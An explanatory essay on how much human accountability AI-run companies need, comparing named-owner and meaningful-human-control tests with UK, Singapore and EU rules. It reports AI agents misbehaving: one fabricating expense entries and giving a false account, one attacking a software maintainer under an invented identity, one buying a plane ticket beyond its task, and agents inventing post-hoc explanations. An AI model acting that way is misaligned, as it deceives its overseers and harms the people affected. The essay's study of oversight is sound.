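# When an AI-run company has too little human accountability: the competing tests

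## What accountability means inside a company, and what changes when AI decides

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as paying an invoice, without a person directing each step. Companies use agents for clerical work and, increasingly, for decisions that managers used to make, such as whom to lend to or which software change to release. An AI-run company is a business in which agents make most or all management decisions, whether or not people own it or work in it. By law and custom, some human being is expected to answer for what a company does to its customers, staff and creditors. As software makes more of the decisions, fewer people take part in each one, and it becomes less clear who should answer. Most firms that use agents are far from AI-run, but they have a milder form of the same problem. Scholars and regulators disagree about how little human accountability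 is too little, partly because they use the word "accountability" for different things.

### Accountability, blame and liability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, defined accountability narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a superior, a court, an auditor or a parliament. The actor has to explain and justify what he or she did, the forum can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences. AI researchers have since adopted this definition.

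This definition excludes several things that are often called accountability. A company that publishes its records is transparent but not yet accountable, because nobody in particular has to examine them. Consulting customers before a decision does not count either, because accountability concerns past conduct. Control is broader than accountability, because a manager who gives orders controls a subordinate even if the subordinate never has to justify anything. Scholars dispute whether the definition should include sanctions. Bovens requires that sanctions be possible, though not that they be used, because otherwise the actor is merely supplying information. He prefers the softer word "consequences", which covers fines, dismissal, bad publicity, and a forum's power to block or amend the decision.

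Suppose a bank's software refuses a shopkeeper a loan because it has confused her with someone else who defaulted. The matching error caused the refusal, but moral blame requires a person who knew or should have known of the fault and could have acted differently. That might be an analyst who ignored a warning about mixed-up records, or there may be no such person. Liability is a legal duty to compensate or bear a penalty for harm, and the law can place it on the bank even if no employee did anything wrong. Accountability exists if somebody at the bank has to explain the refusal to a body, such as an ombudsman or a court, that can reject the explanation and impose consequences.

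These can occur separately. The bank might settle with the shopkeeper and never explain, or a manager might give a full account and turn out to be blameless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that writers often treat responsibility and liability as the same thing, and that focusing on who must pay leaves out much of what people want from responsibility, including answers.

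A human loan officer is an imperfect standard for comparison. An essay on the blog of the American Philosophical Association (APA, 2023) finds fault with both human and computer loan decisions. The officer may be prejudiced, and a system built on past human decisions can reproduce that prejudice. The essay also argues that a computer can consider only the kinds of data its designers provided for, so it misses relevant facts they didn't expect. This objection is stronger against a fixed scoring formula than against a current agent, which can read the shopkeeper's letter of complaint. The open question with the agent is who has to answer for how it treated the letter.

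### How companies delegate and still keep account

A bank's board of directors can't decide every loan, so the bank gives each loan officer a stated limit of authority and a manager to report to. The officer keeps a file on each case so that someone can later reconstruct the reasons for the decision. If the reasons are bad, the manager can retrain, discipline or dismiss the officer. The manager answers to an executive in the same way, the chief executive to the board, and the board to shareholders and, on legal matters, to regulators and courts.

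Bovens describes this pattern in government, where authority passes down from voters to ministers to civil servants and each group answers to the one above it, so people in the middle are both actor and forum. His cases are ministries and European institutions, but a company's chain of command has the same structure. Senior people can be accountable for decisions they never saw. A branch manager, for example, can be accountable for loans she never read, because she chose the staff, set the rules and decided how many files to check. So the fact that no manager looked at a decision does not by itself show that accountability has failed, whether software or a person made it.

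The chain of accountability often works badly even when everyone in it is human. Many people handle a policy, committee members inherit rules they did not write, and some leave before the results appear. Bovens calls this an "interplay between fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". Political theorists had already named it the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that outsiders cannot tell who should answer for it.

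In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers would worsen the problem of many hands, one of four barriers to accountability she identified. The other three were that developers could dismiss harmful faults as inevitable "bugs", people could blame the computer, and firms could own software while disclaiming liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper et al., 2022) revisits her argument for machine learning. All four barriers could arise in the shopkeeper's case. One firm built the model, another supplied the faulty record, a risk committee at the bank set the cut-off score, and a product team left out any route of appeal, so each can blame the others with some justification.

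Bovens describes four ways a forum can decide whom to hold to account. It can hold the organisation itself to account, without looking for responsible individuals. It can call the person at the top, who takes the blame for everyone, though the punishment may then have little to do with what that person did. It can pick any member to answer for the whole, which is quick, but Bovens thinks this is fair only in unusual settings such as a small cabinet. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution. Bovens considers this the fairest approach, but the forum then has to find out what each person contributed, which is difficult when many people were involved or the software is opaque.

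### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, then at the University of Kassel, argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines could leave a forum with nobody to hold responsible, whereas the problem of many hands leaves it with too many candidates. He starts from the premise that it is fair to hold a person responsible only if she had control, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could choose among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who had control, because it states what the machine will do. An operator who uses the machine as described accepts responsibility for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from the description. A machine that goes on learning after delivery changes its own rules, so no manual can list its behaviour in advance. Neither the operator nor the manufacturer can then predict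 a particular action, and Matthias concludes that neither can justly be blamed for it.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift system in an office tower that learns from the flow of passengers. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach an optimum, but that does not help anyone foresee this particular wait. The system learns by trial and error, so some errors are part of its normal operation. Matthias argues that human supervision fails when the machine has better information than the supervisor or handles too many variables too fast, and a company that could put an expert beside every machine would not need the machine.

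This is a strong argument about blame for a single unforeseeable act, but a weaker one about accountability in general. Matthias allows in a footnote that a manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning. He also treats moral responsibility and legal liability mostly as one, although the law can make a firm pay without finding anyone at fault. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* goes further, arguing that autonomous systems need not produce a gap and that a gap need not be a problem. Under Bovens's definition, a bank executive who could not have foreseen a particular refusal may still have to explain why the bank delegated such decisions to the system and what checks it ran. Much of the present dispute is about whether that explanation is enough when the system makes millions of decisions.

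### What AI agents add

Volume strains the ordinary methods first. If an agent makes 10,000 small decisions a day and each takes two minutes to review, one reviewer would need more than forty working days to check a single day's decisions. Managers have always checked samples instead, and they can do the same with an agent's work. But a hundred loan officers make different mistakes, whereas one agent can repeat the same mistake in every file. An agent can also act so quickly that money has left the account, or a refusal has reached the customer, before anyone draws the sample.

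Agents can also hand parts of a task to other agents, so several of them may contribute to one failure. The consulting firm BCG warns that agents in a factory could pursue conflicting targets, and that these conflicts could cascade into production delays. An investigator can interview human staff after a failure, but with agents must depend mainly on the records, which may be part of the fault. BCG describes an expense-report agent that could not interpret some receipts and filled in plausible entries, including the names of restaurants that did not exist, which would have given a manager a complete but false account.

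The deepest difference is that an AI system has no personal stake in the outcome. An employee who may lose a salary or a reputation has a reason to take care beforehand, and Bovens counts encouraging such care among the purposes of accountability. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) point out in *No One to Blame* that nobody can sue or imprison an AI system, and that it cannot feel remorse. A company can retrain an agent or switch it off, but that is closer to repairing a machine than to disciplining an employee. In one incident they examine, an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, attacked the maintainer of a software project who had rejected its proposed change to the code. The agent used an invented human identity and its operator could not be traced, so the only identifiable actor was one that could not bear consequences. They conclude that some gaps of this kind will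 remain, whatever effort people make, unless the arrangement changes.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) disputes part of this. Courts can already seize a ship and sell it to pay a judgment when its owners are out of reach, and the paper proposes that a court might likewise seize an agent's working capital or "arrest" its software. So "nobody can sue it" is true under current law, but the law could change. Seizure does less for the other parts of accountability. Selling a ship compensates the victim and puts pressure on owners who want to keep the ship. If an agent has no owner, it remains unclear whose behavior the seizure would change.

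### How far delegation has gone

Surveys consistently show that companies are handing decisions to AI agents, but their estimates of how many vary widely. In a survey by BCG and *MIT Sloan Management Review*, 10% of companies let AI agents make decisions, and respondents expected that share to reach 35% within three years. Sixty-nine percent of the executives agreed that agents require fundamentally new approaches to management.

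Later figures are higher. In December 2026 the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) published a survey of 1,754 senior leaders in business and government. According to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026), 41% said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions, while only 6% had the means to monitor most or all of their agents, detect faults and recover from them. In the past year, 99% of the organisations had at least one reported problem or near miss with an agent that called for intervention or repair. In another survey, reported in Pogorelec's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026), over half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own.

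The 10% and 41% figures do not establish a fourfold rise, because the surveys asked different people different questions, and "make or approve" covers more than "make". Consulting firms also have an interest in the problem because they sell advice on it. Growth looks more modest and uneven where a survey repeats its own question. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) found that 40% of respondents from companies with revenues above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller companies stayed at 22%.

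Some firms limit what they let AI agents do, and others may be starting to delegate less. In PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), every wholesale firm and 90% of retailers limited agents to looking things up. Plumb's *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (2026) covers organisations that already deploy autonomous agents. In August 2026, 56% of them allowed some changes to live systems without human review or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. Such a steep drop in one month may be partly due to differences in who responded, but it is still evidence against assuming that delegation only increases.

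Agents' abilities have grown more steadily. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. On METR's original chart, that length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An update in November 2026 added tasks that would take people far longer, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. METR's own post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. An agent that works through a long task unsupervised makes many intermediate choices that no person sees. It also fails half of its attempts at tasks as long as its time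 horizon, so someone has to identify the failures.

METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete is more certain than the exact lengths. The reanalysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. It also found that a systematic error in the human timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Work inside companies is also messier than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates on METR's scale with OpenAI's and Google's figures for their own internal work, at an 80% success rate, and found the estimates 33 and 41 times too long.

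For management, the kind of task may matter more than its length. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much of what managers decide is like this, with no answer key and results that arrive late. These are the decisions a forum most needs someone to explain, and a company can hand them to an agent whether or not the agent is good at them.

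Counting the decisions that software makes therefore can't show whether a firm is accountable, because a firm can delegate a great deal and still know who answers for it, or delegate little and lose track. Accountability depends on the people who remain, and the dispute is over which fact about them marks the point at which a company has become too autonomous. It might be whether a named person answers for each decision, or whether that person has real power over it, which philosophers discuss as "meaningful human control". It might instead be whether there is someone a court can make pay, or whether people can still stop the company and correct it.

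## The test of a named person who answers for every decision

A company fails the test of a named person if any decision made by its AI systems lacks a named owner, meaning a person already on record who must explain and justify the decision to a body that can impose consequences. An owner may answer for a single AI system or for a class of decisions, such as all loans to small businesses. The company has to choose the owner beforehand. If it looks for a name only after a failure, it may find somebody to blame, but nobody will have had a personal reason to check the system while it was running.

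### The case for a name

Supporters of the test point out that software cannot bear consequences, so a decision with no person attached can leave no one to answer for it. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) quotes Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore on the result: "The model recommended, the agent acted, the human shrugged." Amit Shah, who runs Instalily.ai, calls the phrase "autonomous decision maker" a "governance fiction" that permits "blame laundering with better vocabulary". An essay on AIhub traces the confusion to two meanings of "autonomy". Kant meant the capacity of rational beings to give themselves moral law, while engineers mean only that a machine works without a person directing it in real time. An agent that pays invoices unsupervised is autonomous in the engineers' sense, but that doesn't mean it can answer for the payments.

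The test is also easy to apply. An outsider can check a register of owners without understanding the model, and a customer with a complaint knows who to ask for. Vincze (2026), in *Who's in control of your business?*, wants companies to show where they use AI, who owns each application, and what evidence they have that someone checks the outputs. If a company can't show this, Vincze calls its assurances "public relations, not governance".

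Many companies would have trouble meeting this test today. *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that managers in a Wharton study said it was unclear who should be held responsible when AI fails at work. Moore (2026), in *UK businesses are more excited about AI than ever before*, reports a similar split among British firms. Describing AI agents as employees may make this worse. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), in *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, studied more than 1,200 managers and found that when the AI was presented as an employee, managers identified 18% fewer errors and individual accountability for errors fell by 9 percentage points.

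### From the IBM page to the 2026 panel

The best-known statement of the idea is a page attributed to an internal IBM training course of 1979. According to the page, "a computer can never be held accountable", and must therefore never make a management decision. Bonderud's *AI decision-making* (2025), on IBM's own website, quotes the page as coming from a training manual, but its origin is uncertain. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, found that the image probably first appeared online in a tweet of February 2017. The person who posted it said that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019, and IBM's archivist searched for the presentation without success. The page is therefore weak evidence of IBM's policy, though the argument can be judged without knowing who wrote it.

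IBM argued that a computer can't be held accountable and so must never make a management decision. This assumes that whoever makes a management decision must also answer for it. Ordinary companies don't work that way. A branch manager answers for loans her staff approve, and could in principle answer for loans that software approves. Under the test of a named person, a computer still can't be held accountable, but it may make decisions as long as a named person answers for each one.

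*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, proposes the weaker requirement that "at least one human entity" should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes. According to a footnote, the entity can be a corporation, so a company could comply without naming anyone. The requirement also covers only harms, whereas the test of a named person covers every decision, including those that turn out well. Shavit and colleagues argued on economic grounds that someone must have an incentive to prevent the harm, and that several parties are often able to do so.

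Shavit and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to buy the ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The firm that developed the model could have made it more reliable, and the firm that deployed it could have required approval for purchases. The user could have chosen not to let it make purchases, and the airline could have required a human's consent. Each can blame the others, and Shavit and colleagues warn that in the worst case, the party held responsible could not reasonably have prevented the outcome.

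*MIT Sloan Management Review* and BCG made the demand for a named individual in September 2026. For five years they have put questions about responsible AI to an international panel of academics and practitioners, according to *Responsible AI and Workforce Impact* by Data Privacy Brasil, whose founder is a panellist. This time the panel considered the statement "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." Of the 29 experts who responded, 55% agreed and 17% strongly agreed, which SmarterArticles adds up to 72%, or 21 people. Five disagreed or strongly disagreed, and three were neutral.

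Elizabeth Renieris of Oxford, David Kiron of the *Review*, and Steven Mills and Anne Kleppe of BCG wrote up the results and added recommendations, including "Name a human accountable for every decision." They reasoned that regulators, courts and boards need someone to hold responsible and are unlikely to accept an AI agent in that role. The experts did not vote on this advice, and the 72% does not measure support for naming individuals. A panellist could agree that agents should not count as autonomous decision makers and still prefer to hold the company as a whole responsible.

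The dissenters also had a point. Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University held that governance can treat agents as autonomous decision makers without failing. Katia Walsh of the investment firm Apollo Global Management opposed treating them that way in high-stakes decisions but thought that elsewhere "it may be just fine". If an agent chooses the order in which a warehouse prints its labels, naming a person to answer for each choice adds paperwork and protects hardly anyone.

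### How a company would apply the rule

Suppose a bank gives its small-business lending to an AI agent. No one can answer for thousands of decisions one by one, so the bank sorts them into classes, according to how much damage an error would do and how easily the bank could undo it, and gives each class one owner. It might let the agent approve loans below £10,000 alone, require a weekly review of refusals, and hold every loan above £100,000 until a person agrees. Deloitte advises companies to settle in advance who is accountable for what, where the approval thresholds lie and when a person must step in, because blame for a failure can spread across design, training data, oversight and business ownership. Enterprise AI World's *Governing the Agents Before They Govern Us* adds that the owner should answer for an agent's behaviour as well as its benefits, so a sales director who takes credit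 for faster lending could not pass complaints about it to the IT department.

The test also requires a record. Savine's *Who gets the blame?* groups logging, named sign-off and a documented role under "accountability friction", the extra work deliberately added to make a decision traceable if it later fails. A sign-off is a recorded human approval, which can come before or after the decision takes effect. Shavit and colleagues suggest a ledger of everything the agent has done, which slows the system less than approvals do. Actions that people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse. The bank also has to save the information the agent used at the time, because if the owner asks months later why the agent refused a shopkeeper, the agent is likely to invent an explanation.

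Owners also change jobs, so each entry in the register needs a name with a start and end date. If it lists only "head of lending", the bank can't tell who was answerable in March. Former owners should still have to explain decisions from their period, although the bank can no longer dismiss someone who has left. If nobody has taken over, pausing the agent is the cautious choice. Shavit and colleagues similarly propose that agents that run too long unsupervised should periodically stop until a human reviews and reauthorises them.

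An agent's powers can grow after someone has agreed to answer for its decisions. BCG's *What Happens When AI Stops Asking Permission* (2025) warns that companies often give a successful agent more autonomy without a full review. A manager who agreed to answer for a tool that drafted refusals may then find that it sends them. Requiring the manager to sign off on each new power would prevent this but would slow upgrades.

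### Britain's Senior Managers regime

British banks have worked under a version of this rule since March 2016. Parliament created the Senior Managers and Certification Regime after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators found it hard to penalise executives who said they did not know what was happening below them. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England, run the regime. It now also covers insurers and most other financial firms.

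People in the most senior posts need a regulator's approval, and each has a statement of responsibilities listing the parts of the business they answer for. Banks also keep a map of how these responsibilities fit together, which makes gaps easier to see. When a senior manager leaves, the firm must take reasonable steps to give the successor the information they need for the job. Below this level, firms must certify each year that certain staff are fit for their roles. These staff include people who approve the use of trading algorithms, so the regime already connects named individuals with one kind of automated decision.

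Under the regime's "duty of responsibility", a senior manager answers for an error only if a regulator shows that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for that area at the time, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. An earlier version of the law would have made managers prove that they had taken such steps, but the government dropped that requirement before it took effect. The standard suits AI fairly well because it concerns what the manager did about the system, not whether anyone could have predicted a particular output.

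One penalty shows how this test can work with technology. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' records to a new computer system, and many customers could not use their accounts. The regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the PRA also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised its outsourcing properly. The PRA judged him on how he had checked that the main supplier was ready, although he had not written the faulty system himself.

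Public penalties of this kind have been rare. Managers may now take more care, or regulators may struggle to prove their cases, and the number of fines is not enough to determine which.

In 2025 the FCA said it did not plan special rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, including the Senior Managers regime. The House of Commons Treasury Committee thought this left too much unclear. In January 2026 it asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year, including on how much assurance senior managers should have about AI that might harm customers. That assurance is harder to specify for an AI agent than it was for TSB's migration, because a bank can ask a supplier for evidence that a system is ready on a given day, but an agent will keep encountering cases that nobody tested.

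### Evidence from teams of AI agents

If naming an owner works, a group with one person in charge of safety should catch more failures than a group in which everyone shares the task. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less because others could act. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested for this effect in *Aligning AI Teams*, but their teams were made up entirely of AI agents, so the results apply to human owners only by analogy.

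In one task the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. The researchers had made it impossible to meet both requirements, so the agents had to choose how far to favour safety over cost. In some runs a single agent did the work, and in others a project-manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five models from the AI company Anthropic.

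With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. The transcripts suggest that this was because teams less often tested the finished program on real data, so they less often discovered that it was missing patients, and were less likely to attempt a fix when they did. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage. Although it was sensible for each agent to keep mostly to its assigned modules, doing so was dangerous for the patients.

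The researchers then had the project manager appoint one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file. Across the five models, this raised the share of cases caught by an estimated 26 points over the ordinary team, about the same as using a single agent, though the effect was uneven on two of the models. The most reliable arrangement combined the lead with a written safety specification for the whole system and raised the share by 32 points. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap, nor did requiring coders to report concerns to the project manager.

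A second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, gave weaker support. The lead or the document alone helped inconsistently, though the two together were again the most reliable remedy. Diffusion of responsibility also explained less of the gap in this task. All five models were from Anthropic's Claude family, and one of them, Sonnet 4.6, also labelled the behaviours in the transcripts.

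These results favour one owner over a rule that everyone is responsible, but they don't isolate the effect of naming an owner. The safety lead could edit any file, whereas the project manager could only read them, so the power to make repairs may have caused much of the improvement. The lead also had no personal stake, so any improvement it brought came from having the job. A human owner would have a personal stake, but could not read code as fast as the agents write it.

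### One name over a hundred thousand decisions

The most obvious objection is that a name means little when the owner sees almost none of the decisions. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, thinks people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents and would outlaw large swarms. An essay on the European Commission's Futurium site, *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, describes reviewers who satisfy the regulator by signing, without doing the thinking a signature is supposed to represent. Shavit and colleagues expect approvals to become a "rubber stamp" when a user must give many quickly.

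Defenders of this test can reply that the named person need not see each decision. The person responsible for a lending agent answers for the choice to use it, the limits on it, the checks on its work and the response to warnings. British regulators judge senior managers in much this way. On this reading, the test requires every decision to fall within a class of decisions that a named person answers for.

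The reply works better for common faults than for rare ones. Suppose an agent makes 100,000 decisions a day and the owner's staff check 200 at random. If 1% of the decisions are wrong, the sample will contain about two errors a day, and an owner who misses the problem for a month has no good excuse. If a fault affects only one decision in 10,000, the sample has about a 2% chance of including a case on any given day. The chance of finding at least one case within 30 days is only about 45%, and by then the fault has affected some 300 customers. An owner can improve on this by checking unusual cases first and giving customers an easy way to complain. But an owner could take every reasonable step and still be unable to explain a particular refusal, except by saying that the checks missed it.

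The bank also needs evidence that its reviewers check files well. In *The ‘human exception’ in AI governance*, Hardoon (2026) complains that rules require close scrutiny of algorithms but rely on trust for the people who oversee them, and argues for holding both to the same standards. A bank could plant known errors among the sampled files and count how many its reviewers find. Without such a test, a complete register shows that the bank has assigned its decisions to people, but not whether they notice errors.

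### A name and a shared system

The panel article's second piece of advice, "Govern the system, not the agent," seems to conflict with its first. The article says responsibility should extend to the developers who built the agent, the company that deployed it and the people who decided what it would be used for. SmarterArticles points out that a company can name one responsible person far more easily than it can organise shared responsibility, and that a court or newspaper will look for that name first.

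The two recommendations are compatible if the owner must account for each decision but others can still share the blame or the cost. In the TSB case, for example, the regulators fined the bank nearly 600 times as much as the PRA fined the bank's former officer. For an agent bought from a supplier, the owner would also need a contract that requires the supplier to hand over records and explain faults. Otherwise the owner would face questions that only the supplier could answer.

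If a regulator checks only the register, a company can pass this test by naming a junior employee who has no say over the agent's limits and no means of stopping it. The company can still truthfully report that every decision has an owner. Scholars call someone in that position a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for an automated system they had little power to control. Vincze, who wants an owner for every application, calls it "accountability theater" when a reviewer lacks the time, training or authority to challenge the AI.

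## The test of real human power over the decision

The test of real power requires whoever answers for a decision to have had the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome. By this test, a company has too little human accountability if its named owners lack any of the four.

Suppose a bank's agent recommends refusing the shopkeeper's loan, and a credit analyst has to confirm the refusal. She lacks information if her screen shows only a score, and she lacks time if it shows the whole file but her workload leaves her forty seconds to read it. She might have both but not know how to read a shop's accounts, or she might see that the refusal is wrong but need a director's permission to reverse it. The bank's records would show the same sign-off in all four cases.

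The case for the test is that blaming the analyst for an outcome she couldn't change is unfair and useless. Matthias relied on the unfairness when he argued for a responsibility gap. Blaming her is useless because a penalty doesn't give her the power to decide the next case better. This argument leaves open whether she needs power over every decision or only over the system that makes them, a question philosophers first debated about weapons.

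### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners and governments who worried about autonomous weapons agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over lethal force, but had no detailed account of what that control was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offered one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, and meant it to apply to civilian systems too. They began by arguing that a human presence is not enough, since an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is "in the loop" but controls very little.

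The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that a person is morally responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this theory by extending the process to include machines, which gave them two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, called tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires a system's behaviour to change when the relevant facts or human reasons change. A good record does not prove that a system does this. In one example, an image classifier told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a lending agent that relies on postcodes might have a low default rate and still refuse a sound business because of its postcode.

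The reasons can come from the system's designers or from legislators, not only its operator, and they can be bad. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack and it does what she wants, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the weapon as under meaningful human control, and she is plainly culpable. Meaningful human control therefore makes it fair to hold somebody responsible, but does not make the system's conduct good.

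Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold him or her responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail even when everyone means well. In their example, the programmers know the machine's limits but assume the commanders are responsible. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the machine because nobody trained them properly.

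A company can meet either condition without the other. Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to collect overdue debts, and the bank's policy is not to pursue people for three months after a bereavement. The agent reads customers' letters and applies the policy correctly, even in unusual cases. But the manager who introduced it has left, and her successor thinks it only sends reminders. The supplier's engineers understand the agent well but think the bank is responsible for how customers are treated. The agent meets the tracking condition but fails the tracing condition. If it starts to go wrong, nobody is both able to recognise the fault and aware that they are responsible for correcting it.

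Now suppose the original manager is still there and knows that the agent detects a bereavement only if the customer ticks a box on a form. She wants to spare grieving customers and accepts that they will blame her if the bank doesn't spare them. The agent keeps demanding money from a widow who explained her situation in a letter. The bank meets the tracing condition, because the manager understands the agent and her own responsibility, but the agent fails to track the reason she cares about.

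Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. Some critics of autonomous weapons hold that a human operator must decide on every attack shortly before it happens. Others reply that commanders keep control if they follow proper procedures when they choose to deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person can have control from a distance in time and space, but they doubt that existing procedures ensure that commanders understand what they are deploying.

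On this view, a credit director who understands the lending agent, sets its limits and can withdraw it has meaningful control over loans she never sees. But her control does little for a shopkeeper who was refused a loan unless someone can also reopen the shopkeeper's case. The power to reverse the refusal afterwards may be enough if the bank can still grant the loan next week. When the bank can't recover a payment, someone needs the power to stop it beforehand.

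### Singapore's advice to companies

Singapore has turned these ideas into practical advice. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026, revised it in May and updated it again in June. One of the framework's four parts is titled "Make humans meaningfully accountable". IMDA concedes that people can't continuously oversee everything agents do at scale. It advises companies to divide up the duties, reserve human approval for the actions that most need it, and audit the people who approve them.

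Under IMDA's division of duties, senior leaders decide what agents may be used for and which data they may access. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents, security teams protect them from attack, and users follow the rules and report faults. In the framework's example from the accounting firm PwC in Singapore, agents draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" answers for responsible use of the system and for ensuring that suitable people oversee it. Engineers maintain the agents, and specialists check the drafts for accuracy before anyone relies on them. This gives each duty to someone with the power to perform it, since a specialist can recognise a false statement about tax and an engineer can change the agent's instructions.

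IMDA, too, recommends clear contracts and access to records for agents from outside suppliers. If the supplier can't provide enough, the company should consider limiting what the agent does, for example by keeping it away from sensitive data.

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, such as final decisions in medicine or law, and for irreversible ones, such as permanently deleting data or making payments. It also recommends approval when an agent behaves oddly, for instance by choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Requests for approval should be short and state the risk, because a reviewer may not be able to decipher pages of raw logs. For high-risk actions, the company can require the reviewer to give written reasons before approving or rejecting them. If the agent can't reach a reviewer, the default should be not to act, so that a reviewer's absence doesn't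 count as consent.

The Chinese technology company Tencent applies a version of this test to CodeBuddy, an agent that writes and runs software. CodeBuddy can read files freely but needs a programmer's permission to edit them, and that permission lasts for one session. The programmer can also permanently allow a type of command within a project. CodeBuddy explains complex commands in plain language, and she must approve any command that looks suspicious, even if it fits a pattern she has already allowed. Permanent permission saves her from constant interruptions, but it covers commands she hasn't seen, so her power over those depends on how well the software detects suspicious ones.

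IMDA's most useful advice for this test is to audit the reviewers. The May version, which drew on comments from more than 60 companies, added measurements of how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals and how long they take. Reviewers who almost never object may be approving automatically, and those who answer very quickly may be tired or may trust the agent too much. Companies can also look for individual reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'.

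These figures are ambiguous, because reviewers also have little to reject when an agent makes few errors. Suppose a reviewer overturns two refusals per 1,000 applicants. If the agent wrongly refused 20, she is probably missing most of the errors, but if it wrongly refused only two, she may have caught every one. The bank can't tell which is true until someone independently rechecks a sample. IMDA gives no figure below which a company should worry.

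Under the framework, reviewers also need expertise in the subject. IMDA warns that people who have agents write software for them may not be able to judge the code. It also warns that an agent's written reasoning may not be the real cause of its action, so an analyst who reads a clear explanation of a refusal may still not know why it was made.

Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that the framework is voluntary, but that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

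### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The European Union has put similar conditions into law, but the main ones do not apply yet. The AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

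Under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and give them the necessary support. Together, the two articles cover information, competence and authority, but neither mentions time. An analyst with forty seconds per file can hardly ever use her right to override the system. A regulator could reasonably treat time as part of the support that overseers need.

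These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, including hiring and assessing creditworthiness, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The amending regulation (on EUR-Lex) attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities, and to the risk of much higher costs. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

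Even when the duties apply, they will cover only part of what an AI-run company does. An agent that screens job applicants will be high-risk, but one that chooses suppliers or sets the advertising budget usually won't be. A company could therefore comply with Article 14 even if nobody in it had real power over most of its management decisions.

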